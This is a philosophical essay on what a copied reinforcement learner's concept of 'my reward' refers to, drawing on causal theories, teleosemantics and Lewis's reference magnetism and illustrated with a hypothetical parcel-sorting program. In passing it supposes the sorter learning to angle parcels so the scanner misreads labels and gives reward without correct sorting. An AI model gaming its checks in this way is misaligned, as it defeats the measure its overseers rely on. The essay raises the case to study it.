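This removes the need to calculate when the copy can first think about B, but it leaves open when the old practice ends. Michaelson grants that his view doesn't explain this, but replies that anyone who thinks linguistic practices can end faces the same question. The copy's old practice may end gradually, since its old records still influence its estimates.

### Slow switching

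Philosophers of mind have studied the same transition in a single person. PhilPapers' *externalism and slow switching* summarises the standard case. Oscar, who has lived on Earth all his life, moves to Twin Earth without knowing it. At first, his word "water" still refers to H₂O. Over time he comes to use it for XYZ, without noticing a change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* compares two accounts of what happens to Oscar's old concept. On the first, a concept of XYZ entirely replaces his concept of water. On the second, which Burge and Paul Boghossian favour, he can gain a new concept and keep the old one, although he can't tell them apart.

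The choice affects whether the copy's memories stay true. The copy inherited the record "my reward for parcel 5,000 was 1", which was true of the original. If the concept changes in old records as well as in present work, the record eventually becomes a false claim about B, which had no reading for that parcel. If the copy keeps the old concept for old records and uses a new one for its present work, the record stays true. An engineer might be able to tell which happened by checking whether the copy stores all its rewards under one label or its network has come to treat records from before the copying differently.

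Slow switching also shows why asking the copy may not help. Burge pointed out that a thought such as "I am now thinking that water is wet" can't be wrong about its own content, because "water" in it refers to whatever Oscar's concept refers to at that moment. If an engineer asks the copy what it means by "my reward", the answer "my reward" is always correct, but it doesn't tell her whether the referent is A or B. Boghossian argued that if Oscar learns he has been switched back and forth but not when, he can't work out whether last year's thoughts were about water or about XYZ, even though he has forgotten nothing. Boghossian took this to suggest that Oscar never really knew what he was thinking. The copy's problem is less severe, since the depot's maintenance log could give the date it was connected to B.

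Midway through the switch, it may be wrong to choose either referent. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) introduced the idea that a term can partially refer to each of several things. On this view, the copy's concept would refer partially to A and partially to B for a while.

The earlier rule, that a belief is true when it is true of both candidates, still works reasonably well when the copy runs beside the original, but it works badly after a split. Register A no longer records anything, so "my reward for the last parcel was 1" is never true of A, whatever the copy's own register shows. Throughout the period of partial reference, even a copy that sorts every parcel correctly would have no true belief of this form about its latest reward.

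### The qua problem

Causal history helps less with the level question. Each time the sorter sent a parcel down the right chute, the scanner approved it, register A showed 1 and the training code changed the weights. All four are part of the concept's history, so the rule that a concept refers to whatever it came from leaves four candidates. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". A causal chain leads back to an event that contains several things, and something has to determine which of them the term picked out.

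Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, shows how the problem arises even for "water". Ostertag borrows the principle that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. For example, only people with untreated syphilis can develop the disease paresis, and most of them don't. If John had untreated syphilis and two friends didn't, that can explain why he got paresis and they didn't. Similarly, if there is no XYZ on Earth, history can explain why our word "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because there was oxygen wherever there was water.

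This also explains why causal history works better for the copy question. Register B played no part in forming the original's concept, so we can use the concept's history to tell A from B, but not to tell the number in A from the scanner's verdict if those two always agreed.

We might look at cases where they disagreed. Suppose that among the first million parcels, the scanner rejected 10,000 correctly sorted ones because of torn labels, and a software bug wrote the wrong number 10 times. Training always corrected the sorter's predictions towards the number, so the number has the best record. But occasional errors don't usually become part of what a term means. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a programmer, Pat, who mistakenly labels three borrowers as high risk. It would be odd to conclude that the network represents the property of being either high risk or one of those three people.

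They describe two ways to develop their account. In the first, the network represents the property that cases with a given label actually share, which favours something closer to the scanner's verdict as the referent of "my reward". In the second, it represents the property that the labeller meant to mark. The depot's owner meant a 1 to mark a correctly sorted parcel, so in this version "my reward" refers to success at the task. The history includes both the owner's intention and the actual readings, so a theory needs a further principle to choose between them.

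A version of the qua problem affects the copy question too. Training could have tied the original's concept to A as that particular register or as the register connected to this machine, since A was both for months. Cappelen and Dever discuss a program called Lockdown, which reports whether it is safe to go outdoors. When someone runs it in Oslo, "safe" means safe in Oslo, and in Stockholm it means safe in Stockholm. They ask what makes such outputs depend on context in this way. If the sorter's concept depends on context in the same way, the copy can think about B from its first parcel, and counting rewards is unnecessary.

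A different training history might settle the matter. Suppose the technician had connected the sorter to a different register every week while it was learning. No register would then stand out in the concept's history, and the only constant would be that the rewards came from whichever register was connected at the time. A concept formed this way more plausibly refers to whichever register is connected. But if the sorter has only ever had register A, the million rewards from A fit both interpretations equally well.

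### The word "reward" in a language model

A language model can acquire a concept of reward from human text before anyone has rewarded it. It can also acquire one later through reinforcement learning, which may shape internal states that predict its own grader's scores. A causal theory of reference has to consider these two histories separately.

Some philosophers doubt that a language model's words refer to anything, because the model has only dealt with strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that those strings have histories. They compare ants whose tracks happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a student who writes the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, and it is all Luke has ever heard about Peano. Luke still says something about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose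 use of the name goes back to Peano, while the ants' tracks aren't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models look more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have settled whether a model belongs to such a community.

Ostertag objects that Kripke's chain requires more than causal links, because each speaker must also intend to keep the name's reference. If language models have no intentions, their words may fall outside the chain. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, accepts for the sake of argument that they have none. On his reading, speakers need the intention when they first learn a name, and afterwards they only need to avoid forming a conflicting one. The initial intention is meant to ensure continuity, and Koch argues that a language model's design does this instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training texts use them.

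In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) replies that this misdescribes the training. The texts supply only data about which words follow which, much as someone could count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. Wheeler concludes that the model doesn't join any chain of communication. He still thinks its sentences can be true or false, because its designers intended it to produce true answers and succeeded. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support because the model is repeating published descriptions. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers a similar objection from Mitchell Green by saying that his own claim is about what engineers build models to do, and doesn't require models to process words as people do.

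*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also gives an example similar to the copying cases. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. No person at the bank is thinking of either of them, but "Samuel" in each message refers to only one of them, because of the form that one of them filled in and the purpose of the bank's system. A depot could connect each sorter to its register with an equally clear record. That record would fix what the depot's messages about "this sorter's reward" refer to, but the sorter's own internal concept might still have a different history.

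Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a word can inherit its reference without anyone intending it to. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative reference, and argue that a language model's words can have it even in new sentences, if the right features of the training text cause the right features of the output.

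If any of these defences works, the word "reward" in a model's output refers to what people use the word for, including the signals that train machines. "Reward" is a general term, so its public history doesn't pick out any particular register. In "my reward", the indexical "my" has to identify whose reward is meant. A copied language model may therefore refer to its own reward from its first sentence, even if an internal state it inherited still refers to the signal that trained the original.

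The public word may also help with the level question. On Putnam's view, people who can't tell elms from beeches use the words correctly because they defer to people who can. A model could likewise use "reward" for whatever reinforcement learning researchers use it for, which is more likely to be the number given to the learner than success at the task. But Ostertag points out that even chemists use "water" for slightly different things in different experiments, and researchers may be as flexible about "reward". Their usage also wouldn't help determine what an internal state refers to if the model doesn't connect that state with the word.

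What a model says about its reward can differ most clearly from what its internal state represents after training ends. Suppose a model deployed without a grader writes "I have no reward now". The sentence can be true even though an internal state that once predicted the grader's scores is still active and, on a causal theory, still about those scores. If the model begins to use the word "reward" to report this state, the word acquires a second source, and we have to ask again which source is dominant.

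A name a model invents can't inherit its reference from human text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, and they argue that the simplest explanation of such names may be that the model has beliefs and intentions of its own. For example, a model might write "call the score for this conversation Q" and then reason about Q. If the name refers, the model's own description fixed its referent. Suppose two instances then continue from the same transcript and receive separate scores. On a causal theory, both instances' uses of "Q" trace back to one act of naming, made when there was only one conversation and no score yet.

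## Function: what the concept was selected to track

According to teleosemantics, a mental state gets a job from natural selection, learning or training, and what the state is about depends on that job. A newborn's heart, for example, has the function of pumping that baby's blood from its first beat, because it descends from hearts that pumped their own owners' blood. Similarly, if the job of "my reward" is to track the reward of whichever program contains it, a copy can inherit that job along with the weights and think about register B from its first parcel. On a causal theory, by contrast, the copy's concept of reward refers to register A at first and moves to register B only after B has supplied enough readings.

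### Where functions come from

Ruth Millikan, who rejected the indexical account of "I" thoughts, also developed the best-known theory of functions. She explains in *Biofunctions* (2002) that a thing has a "proper function" only if it is a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier things whose effects help explain why the copying continued. Those earlier things must also have done better than rivals that lacked the trait. A heart pumps and thumps, but only the pumping kept ancestral animals alive, so only pumping is its function. A thing can have a function it can't perform. A deaf ear still has the function of helping its owner hear, because it descends from ears that did so.

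Training repeatedly adjusts the sorter's single set of weights, so nothing reproduces. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this process is still close enough to natural selection to create functions. Features with useful effects persist in a learner while feedback changes the others, much as traits with useful effects spread through a population. A feature's function is to produce the effect that made it persist. Butlin builds on Shea (2018), whose *Representation in Cognitive Science* treats learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. On this view, the sorter's reward concept has a function if it persisted because of something it did, such as helping the program plan for busy evenings.

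Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. An image classifier has parts with functions but no goals, since its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner can have goals, because its training credits earlier actions for the later rewards they made possible. If the same parcels reach the sorter whatever it does, it has no goals on Butlin's account. If sending a parcel down a full chute causes a jam that reduces reward for the next hour, the sorter can learn to avoid jams for the sake of later reward, and then it has a goal. Its reward concept could have a function, and therefore a referent, whether or not the sorter has goals.

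Butlin also holds that a learner remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its actions still come from the right kind of history. But a new copy hasn't learned anything itself. To explain why its concept has a function, we need Millikan's point that copying passes on functions.

### Senders and users

Signals have senders and users, and versions of teleosemantics differ over which matters more. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Millikan's theory relies mainly on the users. Diving helped ancestral beavers only when there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. False alarms don't change this, even if they are common. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) compares them to sperm, nearly all of which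 die without fertilising an egg, although fertilisation is their function. Inside the sorter, the value estimate is a signal, and its user is the planner, which uses it to choose actions.

Fred Dretske and Karen Neander rely on the sender. Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. For example, a bird may have a visual state that occurs when there are red pellets in front of it. If the pellets taste good, learning connects this state to pecking because the state occurs when red pellets are present. From then on, the state's function is to indicate red pellets. For Neander, a sensory state represents what evolution selected the sensory system to respond to.

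Shea starts from outcomes that selection or feedback has stabilised and that a system achieves robustly, meaning in response to varied inputs and in varied conditions. The content of an internal state comes from the relation to the world, such as a correlation, that the system exploits to achieve those outcomes.

### One inherited function, different referents

If a chameleon's colour is for camouflage, evolution gave its skin the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff explains how Millikan uses such relational functions. On a green leaf, the skin temporarily acquires the more specific function of turning green. On a surface no chameleon has ever touched, it can acquire the function of producing a colour no chameleon has ever had.

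Millikan's main example is the waggle dance of honey bees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the direction and length of its run correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. The other bees then fly there. The mechanism that produces dances has the relational function of sending bees to wherever the dancer found nectar, so today's dance can have the function of sending them southeast to a field that no earlier bee visited. The dance's meaning also depends on where the bee performs it, so two bees in different hives can perform the same dance and send their hive-mates to different fields.

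Two copies of the sorter could be like these two bees. If the function of the reward concept is to track the reward that its own program's actions earn, then each program's thoughts are about its own register, whether or not the original is still running. Kaplan's indexical rule gives the same results, but teleosemantics can also explain why the concept follows such a rule. The concept persisted because it helped the program containing it earn reward.

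Teleosemantics can also help explain what makes a reward a program's own. Suppose again that a technician makes the training code update each program from the other's register. While the original was learning, predicting reward was useful because the program's own actions affected the reward it predicted. The new wiring removes that condition. On Millikan's theory, the concept is still about the reward that the program's own actions earn, but the wiring stops it from performing its function, just as darkness stops a healthy eye from seeing.

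The most doubtful assumption is that the function is relational. Bee dances have pointed to many fields, so no single field could explain why the dance survived. But the sorter has only ever had register A, so its history fits the function "track register A" as well as it fits "track the reward this program earns". The same two readings were possible under the causal theory.

One of Roloff's own examples could support the view that the copy still thinks about A. Critics object that evolution can't have equipped us to think about microwave ovens or democracy. Roloff replies that we may have a mechanism whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever we have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism produces a concept whose function is to collect information about democracy, and the concept keeps that function if she moves to another country. If the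 sorter formed its reward concept this way after encountering register A, the copied concept should still be about A.

Which comparison is right depends on how the program uses the concept. A concept of democracy stores facts about something that stays the same when the thinker moves. The sorter's planner uses the reward concept to choose between actions at its own belt, and it succeeds only if the concept's predictions fit the rewards those actions bring. The predictions would have been just as useful if the technician had installed a different register with the same wiring instead of A. This supports the relational function, and B as the copy's referent, although this argument relies on what would have happened as well as on what did. A program that used the concept only to store facts about register A would be more like Roloff's example.

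If a copy runs without any grader or register, the relational function has nothing to apply to, like the skin of a chameleon with no surface beneath it. The concept still has its general function, but "my reward" refers to nothing. If the function were to track A in particular, then after a split that wiped A, the concept would be more like an emu's wings. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes theories on which only recent selection counts, so that the wings no longer have the function of flight. On such a theory, enough training at register B could give the copied concept a new function even if its original function was to track A.

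### A sorter with no ancestors

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman, whom even his friends can't tell apart from him. But Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so standard versions of teleosemantics imply that none of his states has a function and none of his thoughts is about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

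Suppose a power surge scrambles a blank drive and, by coincidence, leaves exactly the sorter's weights on it. A technician installs the program at a belt next to a proper copy of the sorter. The two programs would sort parcels in the same way, but only the proper copy would have a concept of reward that referred to something. In the encyclopedia's version of the Swampman example, no machine copied Swampman from Davidson. A machine did copy the proper copy from the original sorter, so the Swampman example gives no reason to deny that ordinary copies have thoughts with referents.

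Defenders of teleosemantics have replied in several ways. Neander argues that things in nature that look designed have always come from some design process, so we attribute functions out of habit even to an imaginary thing that has none. Dretske imagines a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. Nothing designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, though we may want to call it that. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts wouldn't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that if such a being is possible, the theory can't reduce thought to function as intended.

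If the program on the scrambled drive went on training, some of its features would acquire functions after a few thousand parcels, because feedback would have begun to stabilise them. Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner also becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

Engineers could also make a second sorter without copying any weights, by training a new network to imitate the original's choices. Butlin denies that such a mimic is an agent, because its training isn't sensitive to how one action leads to later rewards. If the mimic developed a state that resembled the reward concept, the state would have persisted because it helped to match the original's choices, not because it helped to earn reward. Millikan's broad notion of copying might still allow that state to inherit the reward concept's function, since the mimic's choices descend from the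 original's. But on a theory based on the mimic's own training, the mimic doesn't inherit that function, although a file copy would.

### Shared weights: keep or give

When many instances train one set of weights, what the weights learn depends on which rewards the training code credits to which action. Suppose an instance has a fast camera for one minute. If it keeps the camera, its own stream gets a reward of 1. If it gives the camera to the instance at the next belt, which has harder parcels that minute, the other stream gets 3 and its own gets nothing.

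In policy gradient training, the update is the return credited to an action times the direction that makes the action more likely. Let p be the probability of giving, and suppose that a single weight sets p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve. The direction is then 1 − p for giving and −p for keeping. If the code credits each action only with rewards in the actor's own stream, the average update is

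p × 0 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 1 × (−p) = −p(1 − p)

If it credits each action with the sum of both streams, the average update is

p × 3 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 1 × (−p) = 2p(1 − p)

When p is one half, credit from the actor's own stream gives an update of −0.25, which makes giving rarer, while credit from the summed reward gives +0.5, which makes it more common. Whether an instance receives a camera from someone else doesn't depend on its own choice, so on average this contributes nothing to either update.

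Because the instances share weights, they all become less generous together. Suppose the belts form a ring, with each instance able to give to one neighbour and receive from another. Each then earns an average of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 3 = 1 + 2p. Under own-stream credit, p falls towards 0 and everyone's average falls from 2 towards 1, although they would earn 3 each if they always gave. This is a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Own-stream credit selects choices that benefit the chooser's own stream when the other instances' choices stay fixed, rather than weights that make the streams as large as possible.

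Suppose the instances choose by consulting a reward concept. If the concept predicts only reward in the instance's own stream, it favours keeping, and own-stream credit preserves it. If it predicts the pooled reward, it favours giving, and summed credit preserves it. On a teleosemantic theory, the credit rule therefore helps determine whether the concept's function concerns the instance's own reward or the pool's. The weights and wiring of the running program may not show which rule the engineers used, so anyone interpreting the concept would want to see the training code.

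The credit rule doesn't always determine which reward the concept was selected to track. If the instances' choices never affect one another's rewards, training on an instance's own reward and training on the pooled reward reinforce the same actions on average, because the other streams' contributions cancel out. The value estimates could still differ. If ten instances each earn an average of 0.95 per parcel, an estimate trained on an instance's own reward settles at 0.95, and one trained on the pooled reward settles at 9.5.

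An instance trained on summed credit might also have separate concepts of its own reward and the pooled reward, and use only the second to choose. The first could still have the function of tracking the instance's own reward, perhaps because this helps the instance notice a dirty lens. Training might also produce only a habit of giving, without any concept of reward.

### Flies, food and the level question

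A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. Most of them are flies, and flies are food. Jerry Fodor argued that if these properties always go together where frogs live, evolution can't determine which of them the frog's visual state is about. The level question has the same structure, because its four candidates (success, verdict, number and weight change) nearly always went together while the sorter was learning.

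For Millikan, the frog's state means that frog food is present, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when they caught food. To apply this to the sorter, we have to ask what helped its planner persist. When a torn label made the scanner reject a correctly sorted parcel, the correct sorting did nothing for the planner, just as catching a speck of dirt does nothing for a frog. The number used in the update strengthened the planner, or perhaps the change in the weights that followed did.

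An objection from Paul Pietroski counts against choosing the weight change. He imagines the kimu, animals that evolve a liking for red, so they climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise. This saves them from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red things cause in a kimu means "fewer snorf this way". Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would run towards it. Suppose a technician pauses training for an afternoon and the sorter pursues 1s as strongly as before. If its concept were about weight changes, the sorter would be mistaken all afternoon. It seems more natural to say the concept is about the number.

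Papineau answers that Pietroski's readers imagine the kimu with general-purpose vision, which could guide many kinds of behaviour. He grants that such vision might represent red, but sees nothing wrong with saying that a state used only to avoid snorf represents the absence of snorf. By this reasoning, a sorter that uses "my reward" to plan its evenings, compare belts and write reports has a concept of the number. If the state only prepared the weights for an update, the weight change would be a better candidate for what it represents.

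Papineau's own account of the frog relies on what he calls specific functions. The heart's specific function is to pump. Circulating oxygen also depends on the lungs, so it can fail even when the heart is working properly. The specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, which other systems then swallow and digest. The sorter's planner has done its part once the parcel is in the right chute, because the scanner, register and training code do the rest. This suggests that the signals guiding the planner are about success at the task. But if the sorter also has a desire for reward, that desire's specific function is to bring about reward, and the beliefs that serve it are about whatever counts as reward. What the sorter's states are about therefore depends on how its program is organised, and a program could contain states of both kinds.

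Neander thinks that the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system can't respond to nutritional value. She doesn't think it represents the light that reaches its eyes, because evolution selected the system for responding to light only as a means of responding to the object. The sorter's input line responds to the number, and through the number to the verdict and the parcel. But training rewarded predictions that matched the number even when the scanner had made a mistake, so it didn't select for responding to the number as a means of responding to correct sorting. If training is the only selection that counts, Neander's theory seems to imply that the line represents only the number.

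In Dretske's strict version, a state indicates a condition only if the state never occurs without that condition during learning. Suppose the sorter missorted 50,000 of a million parcels, and the scanner rejected all of those plus 10,000 correctly sorted ones. The register then showed 1 for 940,000 parcels, all correctly sorted, so the belief "my reward was 1" indicated success as well as the scanner's verdict and the number in the register. It showed 0 for 60,000 parcels, of which only 50,000 were missorted, so the belief "my reward was 0" indicated the verdict and the number, but not failure. Dretske later treated the different states of an indicator as standing for different values of one quantity. Only the verdict and the number fit both beliefs in this way, and a single software bug that wrote the wrong number would rule out the verdict too.

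Real learning rarely provides such perfect correlations. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2021) argues that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If indication has to be perfect, a learner can't misrepresent anything during training, which is unrealistic. If imperfect indication is enough, success at the task is again a candidate for what the concept was selected to track.

On Shea's account, we need to know which outcome was stabilised by feedback. If the sorter only ever received reward by sorting correctly, that outcome could be either "parcel in the right chute" or "register shows 1". Suppose it also learned to send some parcels past the scanner at an angle that made the scanner misread their labels. It could then produce a 1 with or without sorting correctly, so the 1 would be the outcome it achieved robustly.

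These applications of teleosemantics favour the number more often than the other candidates. In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view by starting from the algorithms. They hold that value estimates stand for expected long-term reward, and that a reinforcement learner predicts a formal environment that its designers specify. Its predictions about this environment needn't correspond closely to physical objects such as parcels.

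But owners also select programs when they choose which ones to copy. The owner copied this sorter rather than a worse one because it put parcels in the right chutes. If she repeats this for many generations, programs will survive because they sort well, whatever values their registers hold. A reward concept that contributes to good sorting would then have one function from training and another from the owner's choices. This fits Millikan's view that no biological device has just one proper function. For a program that people have copied many times, the level question could therefore have two answers, unless something about the present use of the concept favours one.

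### Signals about other signals

The error that corrects a value estimate is also a signal, but its function differs from the estimate's. Buckner reports that Shea argued in 2012 that representations of reward in this kind of learning are metarepresentational, meaning they represent other representations. If the estimate was 0.8 and the reward was 1, with no more reward to come, the error is +0.2, and the learning process raises the estimate. This correction helps only if the estimate was too low. On a theory like Millikan's, the error therefore represents the estimate as too low by 0.2.

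In separate copies, each error corrects that copy's own estimate, so errors of +0.2 at register B and register C are about different estimates. When instances share weights, errors from ten belts can all correct one estimate, though each error comes from a different stream of reward. None of this requires the program to reflect on its own thoughts. As Buckner notes, Shea's claim is about components of the learning system, not the whole agent.

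This distinction matters when looking for a reward concept inside a network, because a state that rises when the sorter earns an unexpected 1 may represent either reward or the error in the estimate. Once the sorter expects a 1 every time, a state that represents reward should stay high, but an error signal should fall to zero.

### Does the distant past matter?

The proper copy and the program on the scrambled drive have the same weights, wiring and prospects, and they will do the same things for the same physical reasons. If we attribute thoughts to programs to explain what they do, it seems wrong to say that, because of something that happened months ago at another belt, only one of them is thinking about its reward.

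One response is to define functions without referring to history. For Robert Cummins, the function of a part is what it now contributes to some ability of the whole system. Millikan accepts this notion as useful, but points out that it leaves no room for malfunction. In the water cycle, the Cummins function of certain clouds is to produce rain, but a cloud that produces none hasn't malfunctioned. A theory of reference has to allow for mistakes, such as a copy's belief that its reward was 1 when it was 0.

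On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state is about whatever it tends to track better as the system learns from its prediction errors. The theory allows for mistakes because the learner itself can detect and correct them. Suppose the original earned an average of 0.9 per parcel through A, and the average at the copy's belt is 0.7. The copy starts with an estimate of 0.9. If the estimate again moves one hundredth of the way towards each new reward, it will be about 0.77 after 100 parcels and 0.71 after 300. For Buckner, the copy's first estimate is already about the reward at B, and is 0.2 too high. On a causal theory, the same estimate would at first be about A, and correct.

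The forward-looking theory thus gives each new copy its own register at once, without assuming that the concept's past function was relational. It treats the program on the scrambled drive the same way as the proper copy. It also answers the level question fairly clearly for simple learners, since the number r is the only one of the four candidates in the formula for the error. A more capable agent might notice that the scanner had misread a label and correct its beliefs about the parcel. Its concept could then come to be about the verdict or about success.

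Buckner's theory differs from Millikan's when something goes wrong with the training. If the technician sets the training code to correct each copy's estimates using the other's register, the estimates of the copy at B will come to match register C. On Buckner's theory, they are now about the reward at C, although nothing the copy does can affect that reward. On Millikan's theory, they are still about the reward the copy earns at B, but the wiring has made them unreliable.

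The theories also disagree about copies that have stopped learning. If engineers freeze a copy's weights and it has no other way to correct its predictions, it no longer tends to get better at tracking anything, so Buckner's theory gives its concept of "my reward" no obvious referent. On Millikan's theory, the concept keeps the function it inherited and still refers to the copy's reward if a register still records that reward.

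## Best interpretation and reference magnetism

Theories based on descriptions, indexical rules, causes or functions each use one kind of fact to explain what "my reward" refers to. Interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis both defended in some form, uses everything the agent does and believes. An interpretation assigns referents to all of the agent's concepts together, and "my reward" refers to whatever the best interpretation assigns to it, even if nobody ever works out that interpretation.

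The theory therefore needs a standard for "best". One simple standard is that the interpretation should make the agent's beliefs true, but Hilary Putnam argued that far too many interpretations do this.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Suppose the sorter has beliefs only about register A, register B and a scanner. It has a name for each (a, b and s) and three predicates. Register A shows 1, register B shows 0, and the scanner writes to A but not to B. We can scramble the sensible interpretation by putting B wherever it had A, the scanner wherever it had B, and A wherever it had the scanner.

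| Expression | Sensible interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | Register A | Register B |
| b | Register B | The scanner |
| s | The scanner | Register A |
| "is a register" | A and B | B and the scanner |
| "shows 1" | A | B |
| "writes to" | The scanner to A | A to B |

The sentence "a shows 1" is true on both interpretations. On the scrambled one it is about register B, but "shows 1" now applies to register B. "b shows 1" is false on both, and "s writes to a" is true on both. If f is the scramble, then for any name a and predicate F,

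f(a) is one of the things in f(F) exactly when a is one of the things in F.

Adding "not", "and" or "every" makes no difference, so every sentence keeps its truth value. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) gives the general proof and an example in which "Billy" and "Taj Mahal" swap referents. Exchanging the two copies in Black's symmetrical universe left all qualitative relations unchanged, whereas Putnam's scramble changes what the predicates apply to, so it works in an ordinary depot with no symmetry.

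The argument also shows a limit of descriptivism. A description can give a new term a referent if the words in the description already have referents, but, as Lewis points out, this doesn't explain how the older words got theirs. If we try to assign referents to the whole vocabulary at once by requiring the agent's beliefs to be true, almost any world can meet that requirement, as long as the beliefs are consistent and the world contains enough things.

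A natural objection is that the scrambled interpretation leaves out the fact that register A causes the sorter's uses of "a". Putnam replied that a causal requirement is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "a refers to what causes uses of a", we can scramble "refers" and "causes" along with everything else. Lewis answered that Putnam confuses making a sentence about causes come out true with assigning referents that really are the causes, and a causal theorist requires the second. Putnam can keep asking what the words in her theory refer to, and she may never win the debate, but her theory could still be correct.

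### Lewis's answer

Lewis preferred a different requirement, which he took from G. H. Merrill. Some things are better suited to be referents than others because of what they are like. Silver things have more in common than metal things do, and metal things have more in common than objects picked at random. Lewis called the better candidates more natural, or more eligible. The view that naturalness helps determine reference is now called reference magnetism.

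Naturalness competes with fit, meaning how well an interpretation matches what the agent says, believes and does. We can write the balance as

score = fit − λ × complexity

Here λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for an unnatural referent. Lewis didn't give a formula, and he thought the trade-off between fit and naturalness was vague, so some indeterminacy would remain.

The complexity of a property is the length of its shortest definition in a basic vocabulary. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011) describes one way to measure it. We write the definition using only a few logical words and predicates for the most basic properties, then count its connectives. If positive charge and a mass of 1 kg are both basic, then "has positive charge and a mass of 1 kg" has a complexity of 1, because it contains one "and". The complexity of an interpretation is the total for all its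 terms. Lewis expected physics to supply the basic properties. Cats and puddles would need long definitions, but most classes would need far longer ones.

This usually defeats Putnam's scramble. The obvious definition of the scrambled "is a register" is "is what the scramble puts in place of a register", which includes the definition of a register and adds to it. Williams points out that a scrambled property might still happen to have a short definition that nobody has noticed.

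### Four contents for "my reward"

Before anyone copies the sorter, there is one program, one machine and one register, so many possible contents for "my reward" pick out the same number every time. The table shows what four of them would pick out after the copying.

| Content of "my reward" | Copy beside the original | Split without an original | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own: the reward of the system this thought occurs in | A for the original, B for the copy | B for one copy, C for the other | The instance's own stream, if the instance is the system |
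| Register A: the reward in A | A for both programs | The wiped register for both | At most one stream, the same for all instances |
| Program: the reward of any system running this program | A and B for both programs | B and C for both | Every stream |
| Bent: the reward in A before the copying and in B after it | B for both programs | B for both | At most one stream, the same for all instances |

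All four fit equally well with everything the sorter did before the copying, so we can give each a fit of 10. To compare their complexity, we count every basic term in the definition and every "and", "or" and "not". We set λ to 0.5.

Suppose the basic vocabulary describes learning systems, and includes "is the reward of", "contains this thought" and "runs the same program as". The own content is then "x is the reward of y, and y contains this thought", which has length 3. The program content has length 5, because it also says that y runs the same program as the system with this thought. The vocabulary has no name for register A, so if it takes five terms to say where A is, the register A content has length 7.

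A second vocabulary could be the depot's equipment list, which has a name for each register but no single term for "is the reward of", so we would have to write "is stored in a register that is wired to" instead. A third could treat programs as the recipients of rewards, with basic terms for "rewards this program" and "this program includes thoughts of this type". Each cell gives the length of the definition, followed by the score.

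| Content | Learning systems | Equipment list | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 3, score 8.5 | 5, score 7.5 | 5, score 7.5 |
| Register A | 7, score 6.5 | 2, score 9 | 7, score 6.5 |
| Program | 5, score 7.5 | 7, score 6.5 | 3, score 8.5 |
| Bent | 20, score 0 | 10, score 5 | 20, score 0 |

The bent content ranks last each time because its definition includes the full definitions of both the register A and register B contents, plus a clause about the date. It resembles Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and blue things after it. The ranking of the other three contents depends on the vocabulary, and each comes first in one.

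Someone could even make the bent content score best by inventing a single basic word for it. Lewis faced the same problem in his theory of the laws of nature, which holds that the laws belong to the theory with the best balance of simplicity and strength. If F means "is in a world where physical theory T holds", then "something is F" is a very short theory that implies everything T does. Lewis ruled out such theories by requiring the basic words to stand for natural properties. The same requirement has to rule out the invented word for the bent content, so the choice of vocabulary can't be a matter of taste.

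If the definitions must be written in the vocabulary of physics, the own content probably has the shorter one. "Contains this thought" mainly specifies a location, whereas "runs the same program as" has to cover chips of every design. But nobody has written either definition, and both would begin with an enormous definition of reward. A small difference between two very long definitions is a weak reason to say that the sorter's thought has one content rather than the other.

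Whether "my reward" refers to the number in the register or to success at the task also depends on the vocabulary used to define them. The number has a short definition in terms of the depot's electronics, while success has a short one in customers' words, such as "parcel" and "address".

### Reward in general

A fifth content, "x is the reward of something", is simpler than the own content. Its length in the vocabulary of learning systems is 1, so with the same fit it scores 9.5. If this content won, a high reward anywhere could satisfy the sorter's desire for high reward, including one that a chess program received in another city.

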